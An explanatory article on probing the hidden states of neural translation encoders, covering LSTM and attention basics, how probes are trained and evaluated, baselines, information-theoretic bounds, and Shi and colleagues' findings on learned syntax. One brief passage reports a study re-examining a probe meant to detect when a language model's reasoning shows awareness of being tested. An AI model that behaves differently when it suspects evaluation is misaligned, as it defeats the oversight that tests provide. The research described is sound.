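# Probing hidden states: what neural sequence models encode about their input, and the early evidence from translation encoders

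## What are hidden states, and why probe those of translation systems?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a trained neural network's internal activations carry about its input. A network that processes text converts each sentence into long lists of numbers. It learns to compute these numbers during training, and nobody chooses what any one of them stands for. To probe the network, a researcher freezes it, collects the numbers it computes for thousands of sentences, and trains a small separate classifier (the probe) to predict a known property of each sentence, such as whether it is in the past tense, from those numbers alone. If the probe does much better than guessing, the numbers carry information about tense. Several of the first networks studied this way were translation systems, partly because of how they work and partly because of what they replaced.

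### How an encoder turns words into vectors

A neural translation system of the mid-2010s had two parts: an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. Both were usually recurrent networks, meaning networks that take in a sequence one item at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Take the English sentence "This time, the firms were ready", an example from Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*. The system first looks up a vector for each word, and one for the comma, in a table whose entries it adjusts during training. At step $t$ the encoder combines the current word's vector $x_t$ with the vector $h_{t-1}$ left over from the step before. In the simplest version, which the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman described in 1990, the rule is

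$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$, and tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The result, $h_t$, is the hidden state at step $t$. After "This" it depends on one word. After "firms" it depends on everything up to that point, in order, and after "ready" on the whole sentence. It has the same number of entries throughout, 1,000 in the models of Shi and colleagues, however long the sentence grows. "Hidden" means only that the vector is neither the input nor the output. Most translation encoders stack two or more such networks, each taking the hidden states of the one below as its input, so that every word has one hidden state per layer.

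Plain recurrent networks train badly on long sequences. Training sends an error signal back from the output through every step, and the signal tends to fade on the way, which leaves the weights with little guidance about words far back. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, eases this with a second vector, the cell state $c_t$:

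$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content that the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. The other three vectors are gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the resulting cell state passes into the hidden state. Felix Gers and colleagues added the forget gate later, according to *xLSTM* (2024). If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate stays at 0, the cell state never changes (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). An LSTM can therefore carry information such as "the subject was plural" across many intervening words.

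Probing studies often use "hidden states" broadly, to cover both hidden states and cell states. Shi and colleagues, for example, use the term although their classifiers took cell states as input.

### How a decoder writes the translation

In the design of Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, the decoder is a second LSTM that starts from the encoder's final state. It assigns a probability to every word in the target vocabulary, and the word chosen goes back in as input for the next step, until the decoder produces a marker for the end of the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps,

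$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_{T'} \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid v, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $v$ is the encoder's final state and the only route by which the source sentence reaches the decoder. A vector of this kind, of fixed length and standing for a whole sentence, is a sentence vector. Sutskever and colleagues used four layers of 1,000 cells, which with cell states and hidden states together came to 8,000 numbers per sentence. They trained encoder and decoder jointly, on 12 million sentence pairs, to make the correct translation as probable as possible.

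Eight thousand numbers may sound generous, but a sentence of 60 words gets no more of them than a sentence of six. The University of Notre Dame's *Machine Translation* (2023), a set of course notes, passes on the complaint of the computer scientist Ray Mooney that one cannot cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector (Mooney's wording includes expletives). Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this bottleneck was why the quality of such systems fell off on long sentences. Their remedy, attention, lets the decoder draw on all the encoder's hidden states. Before writing word $i$ of the translation, it computes a fresh weighted sum of them,

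$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

in which the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. A small network sets the weights by scoring how well each source position $j$ fits the decoder's current state. Bahdanau and colleagues also ran two encoders over the sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and joined their states, so that the vector for each word reflected what came after it as well as what came before. Their example is "the man", which becomes "l'homme" in French. Whether "the" should come out as "le", "la", "les" or "l'" depends on the next word, and the weights for "l'" duly fell on both English words.

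Attention affects which vectors researchers probe in an encoder. Without it, everything the decoder receives about the source passes through one vector, so researchers can probe that vector. Shi and colleagues left attention out of their models for this reason. When a model has attention, the information can be spread over the whole sequence, and researchers tend to probe each word's vector instead.

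The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies most current language models, processes all positions at once instead of reading step by step. Each layer computes a new vector for every position, using attention to mix in information from other positions. The transformer still produces one hidden state per word per layer, so the same kinds of probes work on it.

### Why translation was an early test case

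Probing needs properties with known answers, and linguists had been annotating sentences for decades. A part-of-speech tag gives the grammatical class of a word in its context. In "This time, the firms were ready", "This" and "the" are determiners, "time" is a singular noun, "firms" a plural noun, "were" a past-tense verb and "ready" an adjective. The context matters, since both "time" and "firms" can be verbs elsewhere. A constituency tree groups the words into phrases nested inside larger phrases. Written with brackets, the tree for this sentence is roughly

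(S (NP This time) , (NP the firms) (VP were (ADJP ready)))

where S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and ADJP for adjective phrase.

BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality, compares a system's output with a human reference translation. It calculates the proportion of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also appear in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, and penalises output that is too short. Suppose the reference is "Cette fois, les entreprises étaient prêtes" and a system writes "Cette fois, les sociétés étaient prêtes". Counting the comma as a word, six of the seven single words match, four of the six pairs, two of the five triples and one of the four runs of four. The score is about 49 out of 100, although most readers would accept the translation. Researchers therefore compute BLEU over thousands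 of sentences and use it mainly to rank systems on the same test set. On an English–French test set, adding attention raised the score of Bahdanau and colleagues' models from 17.8 to 26.8 when they were trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Sutskever and colleagues reached 34.8 without attention, by combining five LSTMs and feeding in the source words in reverse order, while an older phrase-based system scored 33.3.

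The older systems came in two main families. Phrase-based systems assembled a translation from stored translations of short word sequences. Syntax-based systems worked with trees like the one above, for the source language, the target language or both, using grammar supplied by their builders. The neural systems trained on pairs of sentences as plain strings of words, without being given any grammar, yet translated about as well. Shi and colleagues asked in their title whether the encoder had learned the grammar of the source sentence as a by-product. If it had, explicit grammar might be unnecessary; if it had not, adding some might improve the translations.

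Translation systems can also be compared with autoencoders, which are encoder-decoder systems trained to reproduce their input. An autoencoder can have the same design as a translation system and train on the same source sentences, but its task is different. If a probe can recover tense from the translation encoder but not from the autoencoder, the translation task is a good candidate for the cause.

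### Where the method came from

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the approach to two studies of static word vectors, which, unlike hidden states, are the same for a word in every context. In one of them, *What's in an Embedding?* (2015), Köhn thought that plugging word vectors into a larger system and watching its score gave little insight into what the vectors contained. He instead trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, case, gender, number, tense and two facts about a word's place in the sentence from the vector alone, in up to seven languages. He compared the results with a floor, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, and an approximate ceiling, the accuracy of giving each word its own most frequent label. He used this ceiling because a static vector cannot distinguish the past "put" from the present "put". The better vectors came close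 to it on every task.

In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) tested for facts about the world instead. They trained a classifier to predict entries in a public database from the vectors of 260 countries, and tested it on countries it had not seen in training. On yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of an organisation, accuracy was 90 per cent, between a baseline of 86 and an upper bound of 96. The classifier predicted latitude and longitude well, but did worse than the baseline on the numeric codes that a standards body assigns to countries, as one would expect of arbitrary numbers. It also predicted telephone calling codes well, though they look just as arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to geography, since codes beginning with 2, for instance, are African. The vectors therefore need not have held calling codes as such,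 because information about location would have been enough to predict them. The same doubt can arise with any probe whose target is correlated with something else.

In 2016 several groups moved from studying static vectors to studying the states that a network computes as it processes a particular input, and they used different terms for what they did. Shi and colleagues, who worked on translation encoders, wrote of predicting syntactic labels. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested sentence vectors for length, word content and word order. The term "diagnostic classifier" comes from a 2016 workshop paper, which Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) expanded into a study of networks that do arithmetic, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*.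 "Probing task" became the usual name for the prediction problem, and "probe" for the classifier.

"Probe" in that sense appears in work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their classifiers to thermometers placed throughout a network, which take readings without altering what they measure. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a linear probe misclassified 94 per cent of held-out images when applied to the earliest block they measured and 31 per cent when applied to the last. The error fell even between blocks with outputs of equal size, so the larger outputs of later blocks do not fully explain the improvement.

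A linear probe can do better on deeper layers even though no layer holds more information about the image than the one before it, since each layer computes its output from the previous layer. Alain and Bengio explain this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would warn someone in time to escape. Similarly, deeper layers hold the information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily.

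### Present, readable and used

Saying that a network "encodes" something can mean three different things. Belinkov notes that researchers discuss the quality, readability or usability of representations, often without defining any of these terms, so it helps to define them.

Information is present in the hidden states if some function, however complex, could recover it from them, just as a lion is present in a hexadecimal printout of its image. Information is readable if a probe of a stated, limited kind can recover it. The kind of probe matters because one with a hidden layer may find information that a linear probe misses. Information is used if changing or removing it inside the model changes the model's output.

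When a system translates "This time, the firms were ready" into French, information about the past tense is present in the encoder's final vector if any computation could extract it. It is readable by a linear probe if a weighted sum of the vector's entries separates past from non-past sentences. It is used if erasing it from the vector would change what the decoder writes where "étaient" should appear. Information that is readable or used must also be present, but it can be readable without being used and, in principle, used without being readable by a given probe.

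## How is a probing experiment carried out?

A probing experiment involves two models and two datasets, described here in the notation of Belinkov's review. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$. In a translation system, $x$ might be an English sentence and $\hat{y}$ its French translation, and $f$ learns from an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$ of sentence pairs. At layer $l$, $f$ computes a hidden state $f_l(x)$, which the probe $g$ maps to a predicted label $\hat{z}$. The probe learns from a separate and usually much smaller probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P$, which pairs each sentence with its correct label $z$. The probe's score depends on both models and both datasets, so Belinkov writes it as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$.

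### The steps in order

Shi and colleagues' test for grammatical voice (active or passive) is among the simplest probing experiments. They trained an English–French system on text with 110 million English words, then froze its weights. They ran 10,000 further English sentences through the encoder and, for each one, saved a cell state that the decoder would have received, a vector of 1,000 numbers. They trained the probe on 9,000 of these vectors with their labels and tested it on the other 1,000, of which it labelled 92.8 per cent correctly.

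The encoder $f$ must stay frozen while the classifier $g$ trains. Belinkov (2018) explains in the thesis *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning* that the error signal from the labels updates only the weights of $g$. If it also reached $f$, the encoder would start to learn voice from the labels, and a good score would no longer be evidence of what the encoder had learned from translation. Freezing also reduces computation, because the researcher can compute the states once and store them. The rest is an ordinary classification problem on a table with 10,000 rows, 1,000 columns of numbers and one column of labels.

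Researchers still follow these steps with current language models. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of three open models, using the hidden states at the end of each written reasoning step. They used 80 per cent of the data for training and 20 per cent for testing. One property they probed for was the number of brackets still open at that point in a string.

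### The probe

Write $h$ for the state $f_l(x)$. For a yes-or-no property, the usual linear probe is logistic regression:

$$P(z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The probe multiplies each entry of the state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and converts the sum $s$ into a probability. A sum of zero gives 0.5, so the probe predicts "yes" whenever the sum is positive. Training searches for the $w$ and $b$ that make the cross-entropy loss small:

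$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(z_i \mid h_i)$$

The probe's loss is the average, over $N$ sentences, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. The loss is zero if that probability is always 1, and it rises most when the probe assigns the correct label a probability near 0. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

When a property has $K$ possible labels, one-versus-rest prediction uses $K$ logistic regressions, each of which separates one label from all the others. The prediction is the label with the highest probability:

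$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_k \, \sigma(w_k \cdot h + b_k)$$

Shi and colleagues had 45 part-of-speech tags, hence 45 regressions and about 45,000 weights.

A probe with one hidden layer first computes an intermediate vector of its own:

$$P(z = k \mid h) = \text{softmax}_k\big(V\,\text{ReLU}(Wh + a) + c\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Softmax exponentiates each of the $K$ scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2017) used a probe of this type with a hidden layer as wide as the encoder's state, typically 500 units. With 42 Arabic part-of-speech tags, such a probe has about 270,000 weights, compared with 21,000 for a linear probe on the same states. Training stopped once the loss on a separate development set had not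 improved for five passes through the training data.

### A worked example

Suppose an encoder's states have only two entries and the probe predicts tense. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns show the probe's output after one training step.

| Sentence | State $h$ | Label | Sum $s$ | P(past) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms were ready | (2, 1) | past | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| The firm was ready | (1, −1) | past | 0.75 | 0.68 |
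| The firms are ready | (−1, 1) | non-past | −0.75 | 0.32 |
| The firm is ready | (−2, −1) | non-past | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The probe starts with $w = (0, 0)$ and $b = 0$, so it gives every sentence a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 1 bit. A training step of size 1 adds to $w$ the average of $(z_i - p_i)h_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 for past and 0 for non-past, and $p_i$ is the probe's current probability of past. At the start $z_i - p_i$ is 0.5 for the past sentences and −0.5 for the others, which gives

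$$w = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[0.5(2,1) + 0.5(1,-1) - 0.5(-1,1) - 0.5(-2,-1)\big] = (0.75,\ 0)$$

and leaves $b$ at zero. The second weight is zero because the second entry follows the number of the subject, which is balanced across the two tenses. The probe now labels all four sentences correctly, and its loss has fallen to 0.42 bits. More steps would go on enlarging the weights indefinitely, since the two groups are perfectly separable. Many researchers, Ye and colleagues among them, therefore add a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation).

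The test uses new sentences. If "The shops were empty" has the state (1.2, 1), its sum is 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9 and its probability of past is 0.71, so the probe correctly predicts past. If "He opens the window" has the state (0.4, −1), its sum is 0.3 and its probability of past is 0.57, so the probe again predicts past, which is wrong. Accuracy on the two sentences is 50 per cent. The average loss is 0.86 bits, and it would have been higher if the probe had given the second sentence a higher probability of past.

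The same four states show what a hidden layer adds. Suppose the label were "yes" for the first and last sentences in the table and "no" for the middle two. The two states in each pair average to (0, 0). If a weighted sum put one pair above a threshold and the other below it, (0, 0) would have to be both above and below that threshold, so no linear probe can separate the pairs. Two hidden units are enough to separate them, because ReLU$(h_1 + h_2)$ plus ReLU$(-h_1 - h_2)$ is 3 for the "yes" sentences and 0 for the "no" sentences.

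### Layer, position and pooling

Researchers often probe every layer because the same information can be easier to decode from one layer than from another. The highest score across layers will look good partly by luck. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on development data and reporting its score on separate test sentences.

The position of the probed state also matters. Shi and colleagues used the final state to probe for a property of the whole sentence, and the state immediately after a word to probe for a property of that word. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, contrast "love is blind", where "love" is the subject, with "greed can blind love", where it is the object. After reading only the first word of "love is blind", an encoder that reads only forwards cannot determine which role "love" will play,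 so a probe's failure at that position would give the researcher little evidence about how well the encoder captures grammar.

Instead of taking the final state, an experimenter can pool the states of all positions into one vector. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, trained English–French encoders with each method. For pooling, they used max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each entry across the sentence. One of their tasks was to detect whether someone had replaced a noun or verb in the sentence with another word. Their probe scored 52.0 per cent on the final states, barely above guessing, and 73.2 per cent on the pooled ones. A max-pooled encoder with random weights did just as well, so the gain came from pooling rather than from learning to translate.

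Small mistakes in collecting the states can also change a result. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes one in which software adds the beginning-of-text marker twice. With both markers present, a probe on the model Mistral-7B-Instruct performed at chance. Removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the score.

### The source of the labels

Hand-annotated sentences are scarce, so researchers often label sentences automatically. Shi and colleagues used rules to derive voice and tense from parse trees. Conneau and colleagues used an automatic parser, and one of them, a trained linguist, checked 200 test sentences per task and found that 88.0 per cent of the labels for the subject's number were correct. A score on such data measures agreement with the parser, including its mistakes. An encoder that Conneau and colleagues trained to produce the same parser's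 trees scored 95.1 per cent on the subject-number task, which suggests that it had also learned the parser's errors.

For one Arabic–English encoder, Belinkov and colleagues report part-of-speech accuracy of 80.3 per cent on hand-annotated tags and 89.6 per cent on automatic ones. The nine-point gap could have any of three causes. A tagger's output may be more regular than human judgements and so easier to predict. The automatic set was also larger (2.7 million training words against 0.5 million), and it came from the corpus of talks used to train the translation system.

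### Training size and shared words

A linear probe with 1,000 weights and a constant can fit almost any set of 1,001 vectors perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a probe is judged only by its score on held-out sentences. The size of the training set affects that score and can change which layer scores higher. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, probed a two-layer translation encoder for supertags, 1,327 detailed labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. The second layer scored higher when the probe was trained on all the training sentences (92.2 per cent to 91.6), but the first scored higher when it was trained on 1 per cent of them (81.2 to 77.3). The size of the test set limits how precise the score is. On Shi and colleagues' 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of 92.8 per cent has a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

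Splitting sentences at random can make the test unfair. If "the" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, a probe can recognise the word from its state and recall the tag that went with it. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) recounts how Bisazza and Tump found that probes on translation encoders could predict even a random feature with high accuracy, as long as the same words appeared in training and testing. To prevent this, they used half of the vocabulary for training and the other half for testing. Random labels later became the basis of control tasks.

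Conneau and colleagues took a similar precaution with tense by ensuring that no target verb form appeared in both sets. Some cues remained, because the other verbs in a sentence tend to share the main verb's tense. A simple classifier that used only the words of each sentence, without any encoder, still reached 77.7 per cent accuracy.

Near-copies of whole examples cause worse problems. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used pairs of almost identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one text from a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at one layer was 24 per cent, far below guessing. When the split kept pairs together, accuracy at that layer rose to 56 per cent.

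Stricter tests hold out whole groups of examples. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains on seven types of scenario and tests on the eighth. It runs separate experiments for the Chinese and English versions so that no probe trains on a translation of its test items. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) holds out one whole collection of language learners' essays at a time. Within a single collection, the exam question may determine both the topic and the expected level, so a proficiency probe can succeed by recognising topics. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) goes further by constructing test sets that differ as much as possible from the training data, including for two of Conneau and colleagues' tasks.

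### Baselines and upper bounds

An accuracy of 92.8 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline. In Shi and colleagues' test set, 82.8 per cent of the sentences were active, so a classifier that always answered "active" would have scored 82.8 per cent, which is called the majority baseline. Compared with that baseline, the probe cut the error rate by more than half, from 17.2 per cent to 7.2 per cent. Conneau and colleagues balanced their classes, so the majority baseline for a yes-or-no task in their study is 50 per cent.

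For properties of words, the majority baseline is too easy to beat. A stronger baseline gives each word its own most frequent tag, which is 89.9 per cent accurate on Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech data. Köhn used the same measure as an approximate upper bound for static vectors. A probe on hidden states has to exceed this baseline to show that the states encode anything from the context.

A classifier that sees only the words is also a useful baseline for probes of sentences. *PRISM* (2026) re-examined a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem had trained in 2025 to detect when a language model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. The probe was 95.1 per cent accurate, but a classifier given only the words of the same sentences reached 96.5 per cent, mostly by relying on words such as "test" and "hypothetical". The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the hidden states represent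 awareness beyond those words. Other studies compare a trained encoder with an untrained one to separate the effect of training from the effects of the encoder's design and input.

An upper bound shows how much better a probe could have scored. Belinkov lists three sources: human performance, the best published result on the task, and a dedicated model that learns to predict $z$ directly from $x$. Shi and colleagues used the third, training a network of the same design as their translation systems to write out parse trees. Upper bounds are also subject to error. Conneau and colleagues' figure of 88.0 per cent comes from 200 sentences, so its margin of error is about 4.5 points either way.

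### What the score measures

Cross-entropy has a more exact interpretation than accuracy, which Pimentel and colleagues set out in terms of information theory. Before anyone looks at the hidden state, the uncertainty about the label $Z$ is its entropy,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

The uncertainty that remains once the state $\mathbf{h}$ is known is the conditional entropy $H(Z \mid \mathbf{h})$. The difference between them is the mutual information, the number of bits that the state supplies about the label:

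$$I(Z; \mathbf{h}) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid \mathbf{h})$$

Nobody can compute $H(Z \mid \mathbf{h})$ directly, because the true probabilities $p(z \mid \mathbf{h})$ are unknown. A probe supplies an approximation to them, $q(z \mid \mathbf{h})$, as *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) puts it. Since $-\log q = -\log p + \log (p/q)$, the probe's expected loss on new data splits into two parts:

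$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Z \mid \mathbf{h})] = H(Z \mid \mathbf{h}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss is never smaller than the conditional entropy. Therefore

$$I(Z; \mathbf{h}) \geq H(Z) - \text{loss}$$

Suppose 83 per cent of sentences are active and 17 per cent passive. The entropy of the label is then about 0.66 bits. If a probe has a held-out loss of 0.25 bits, the states contain at least 0.41 bits of information about voice, out of a possible 0.66.

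Shi and colleagues reported accuracy rather than loss, but accuracy gives a weaker bound of the same kind. Fano's inequality implies that an error rate of 7.2 per cent on a yes-or-no label leaves at most 0.37 bits of uncertainty about that label. Their encoder's final state therefore carried at least 0.29 bits about voice.

Researchers must measure the loss on held-out sentences, because a probe that has memorised its training data can have a training loss near zero whatever the states contain. The held-out loss is still an estimate, which becomes more reliable as the test set grows. A high loss doesn't show that the states lack the information, since the probe may have been too simple or had too few examples to extract it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound, but others dispute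 this. The bound can show that the states contain the information, but testing whether the decoder uses it requires interventions.

### Properties chosen in advance

The experimenter must first choose a property and find sentences labelled for it. Belinkov points out that this ties research to the available annotated datasets, many of them in English, and to properties that researchers already expect to matter for the model's task. An encoder might organise sentences by a distinction that helps with translation but has no name in any grammar, and probes for tense, voice and number would miss it. Belinkov mentions that Michael, Botha and Tenney tried to loosen this restriction in 2020 by having a probe learn its own clusters while predicting a broader property. Some clusters matched familiar categories, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others matched nothing annotated in the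 common datasets.

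## Do translation encoders learn the grammar of the source sentence?

Shi and colleagues compared five networks that differed mainly in what they were trained to output. All five took English input, used two-layer LSTMs with 1,000 units per layer, and had no attention. One network translated into French and one into German. One autoencoder reproduced ordinary English sentences, and another reproduced English sentences whose words had been scrambled. The fifth network, a neural parser, output the sentence's constituency tree as a string of brackets and labels.

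The autoencoders served as a lower bound, since copying a sentence seems to require no grammar, and the parser as an upper bound. Both autoencoders copied well, at about 89 BLEU. The translation systems were mediocre, at 24.6 BLEU for French and 12.6 for German, so the experiment examines what an encoder learns even when its system translates rather badly.

### Five labels

Shi and colleagues derived five labels from the parse trees. The labels for the sentence "This time, the firms were ready", or for the word "ready" where a label applies to a single word, are roughly as follows.

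| Label | What it records | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | active or passive | 2 | active |
| Tense | past or non-past | 2 | past |
| Top-level constituents | the phrases directly below the sentence node | 20 | NP, NP, VP |
| Part of speech | the word's grammatical class | 45 | adjective |
| Smallest phrase | the lowest phrase that contains the word | 24 | ADJP |

The 20 values for top-level constituents are the 19 most frequent sequences and "other".

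On 1,000 test sentences, the linear probe for voice was 92.8 per cent accurate on the French system's encoder and 82.7 per cent accurate on the autoencoder. Always guessing "active" would have scored 82.8 per cent. In the full comparison of five networks, probes on the two translation encoders and the parser reached about 95 per cent for both voice and tense, while probes on the two autoencoders did about as well as always guessing the most common label.

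The voice result corrected an earlier conclusion by Sutskever and colleagues, who had plotted their translation encoder's states for a handful of phrases in two dimensions and found them "fairly insensitive" to whether a phrase was active or passive. Their plot kept only the two directions along which the states varied most. A probe that uses all 1,000 entries can find a property that varies along another direction, even too weakly to show in such a plot.

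On the other three labels, all five networks beat the majority baseline, though beating it is a weak test for properties of words. The translation encoders did much better than the autoencoders on all three. Whether they translated into French or German made little difference to their scores, despite the gap in translation quality.

Shi and colleagues probed both layers of their translation encoder. They could predict parts of speech and the smallest phrase around each word more easily from the lower layer, and sentence-level labels, especially tense, more easily from the upper one. They suggest that the lower layer preserves local features while the upper layer stores more abstract, global ones. Results from only two layers are weak evidence for a claim about depth, but deeper encoders later showed a similar division, including for word forms.

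Shi and colleagues also searched for the ten most informative units for each label. They used recursive feature elimination, which trains the probe on all 1,000 units, deletes the units with the smallest weights, retrains on the remainder, and repeats until ten are left. For voice and tense, ten units did almost as well as 1,000. For the labels with more values, accuracy dropped a good deal, except for parts of speech in the parser's lower layer, where ten units retained most of the accuracy. They conclude that the parser concentrates information about parts of speech in a few units, whereas translation encoders spread the information more widely. Ten units are enough for a probe to predict voice and tense, but the other 990 may carry the same information, because the procedure can delete redundant units without reducing accuracy.

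### Extracting whole trees

Logistic regression predicts a single label, so it cannot produce a parse tree. To test for trees, Shi and colleagues used a decoder as the probe. They froze a trained encoder, attached a new decoder with random weights, and trained only the decoder to output trees. They used the same 8.2 million pairs of sentences and trees as for the neural parser. About 162,000 of these trees came from existing treebanks, and an automatic parser supplied the rest. The decoder's vocabulary had 121 symbols, too few to include the words, so its trees have part-of-speech tags in place of words.

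Their main measure was labelled F1. It treats a tree as a set of phrases, each with a label and a span of words. Precision is the proportion of predicted phrases that also appear in the correct tree, recall is the proportion of correct phrases that the prediction contains, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The correct tree for "This time, the firms were ready" has five phrases: S, NP, NP, VP and ADJP. Suppose a decoder labels "This time" as a prepositional phrase and leaves out the ADJP. It predicts four phrases, three of them correctly, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and F1 is 67 per cent. Tree edit distance, the other measure, is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. Here it is two, one relabelling for "This time" and one insertion for the ADJP.

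The test set was a standard collection of 2,416 newspaper sentences.

| What the encoder learned to do | F1 | Trees scored for F1 | Average edit distance | F1 on 569 shared trees | Part-of-speech accuracy on shared trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy scrambled English | 46.6 | 818 | 34.4 | 58.7 | 54.3 |
| Copy English | 59.4 | 796 | 31.3 | 70.9 | 68.0 |
| Translate into German | 80.3 | 974 | 17.1 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
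| Translate into French | 79.3 | 1,093 | 17.8 | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| Parse | 89.6 | 2,362 | 11.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

The first column of scores is biased, because the scoring software rejects any tree with the wrong number of leaves. If a sentence has 23 words and the decoder outputs 22 tags, the spans no longer line up and F1 is undefined. The parser almost always produced the right number of leaves, but the decoder did so for only 45 per cent of sentences with the French encoder and 33 per cent with the ordinary autoencoder. Long sentences are the hardest to get right without attention, so each F1 score is an average over a different set of sentences, probably an easy one. The parser's 89.6 covers nearly the whole test set, so comparing it with the translation encoder's 79.3 makes the encoder look better than it is.

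Edit distance avoids most of this problem because it doesn't require matching leaves and covers at least 2,340 sentences for every network. The ranking is much the same. Trees from the translation encoders need about 17 or 18 corrections, compared with 31 for the ordinary autoencoder.

The last two columns avoid the bias in another way, by scoring every network on only the 569 sentences for which all five produced a scorable tree. These sentences are short, averaging 12.5 words against 23.5 in the full test set. All the scores rise, and French now scores higher than German, so the small German lead in the first column may have come only from the choice of sentences. The gap between the French encoder and the ordinary autoencoder is still 16 points, down from 20.

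Part of the 86.6 may be due to the decoder rather than the encoder. A decoder trained on eight million trees has learned a lot about what English trees look like, and it still reached 58.7 with the encoder that learned to copy scrambled sentences. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions from the absolute scores and instead compare encoders, since the new decoders had the same design and training data. By that comparison, the tree is much easier to recover from the translation encoders' states than from the autoencoders' states, but harder than from the states of an encoder trained for parsing.

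On the shared sentences, the trees from the French encoder contained between one and three times as many wrong brackets as the parser's for most types of error. For "sense confusion", in which the head word of a phrase gets the wrong part of speech and spoils the structure around it, they contained over 16 times as many. In one example, the decoder tagged "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition, so the tree lacked the prepositional phrase it introduces. Sense confusion caused nearly one wrong bracket per sentence, about a third of the total for the eleven types of error that Shi and colleagues counted, compared with a twentieth for the parser. Many of the errors in the larger structure therefore arose because the translation encoder's states failed to convey a word's part of speech.

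### The autoencoder puzzle

The autoencoder's failure on voice is odd, because a network that can reproduce a sentence almost word for word must have kept whatever makes the sentence active or passive. One could use the autoencoder's own decoder to recover the sentence from its final states, parse the result, and apply the rules that Shi and colleagues used to label voice. They point out that this approach would work for parse trees.

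The argument can be written in the terms of information theory. Let $s$ be everything the encoder passes to the decoder, $d$ the decoder, and $r$ the parser together with the voice rules. The procedure computes $r(d(s))$, which depends on nothing but $s$, and processing cannot add information about the label $Z$, so

$$I(Z; s) \geq I\big(Z; r(d(s))\big)$$

Suppose the procedure gave the right voice for 95 per cent of sentences, which is plausible for a system that copies at 89 BLEU. By Fano's inequality, at most 0.29 of the original 0.66 bits of uncertainty about voice would remain, so the states would contain at least 0.37 bits of information about it. The linear probe's accuracy alone gives a lower bound of zero.

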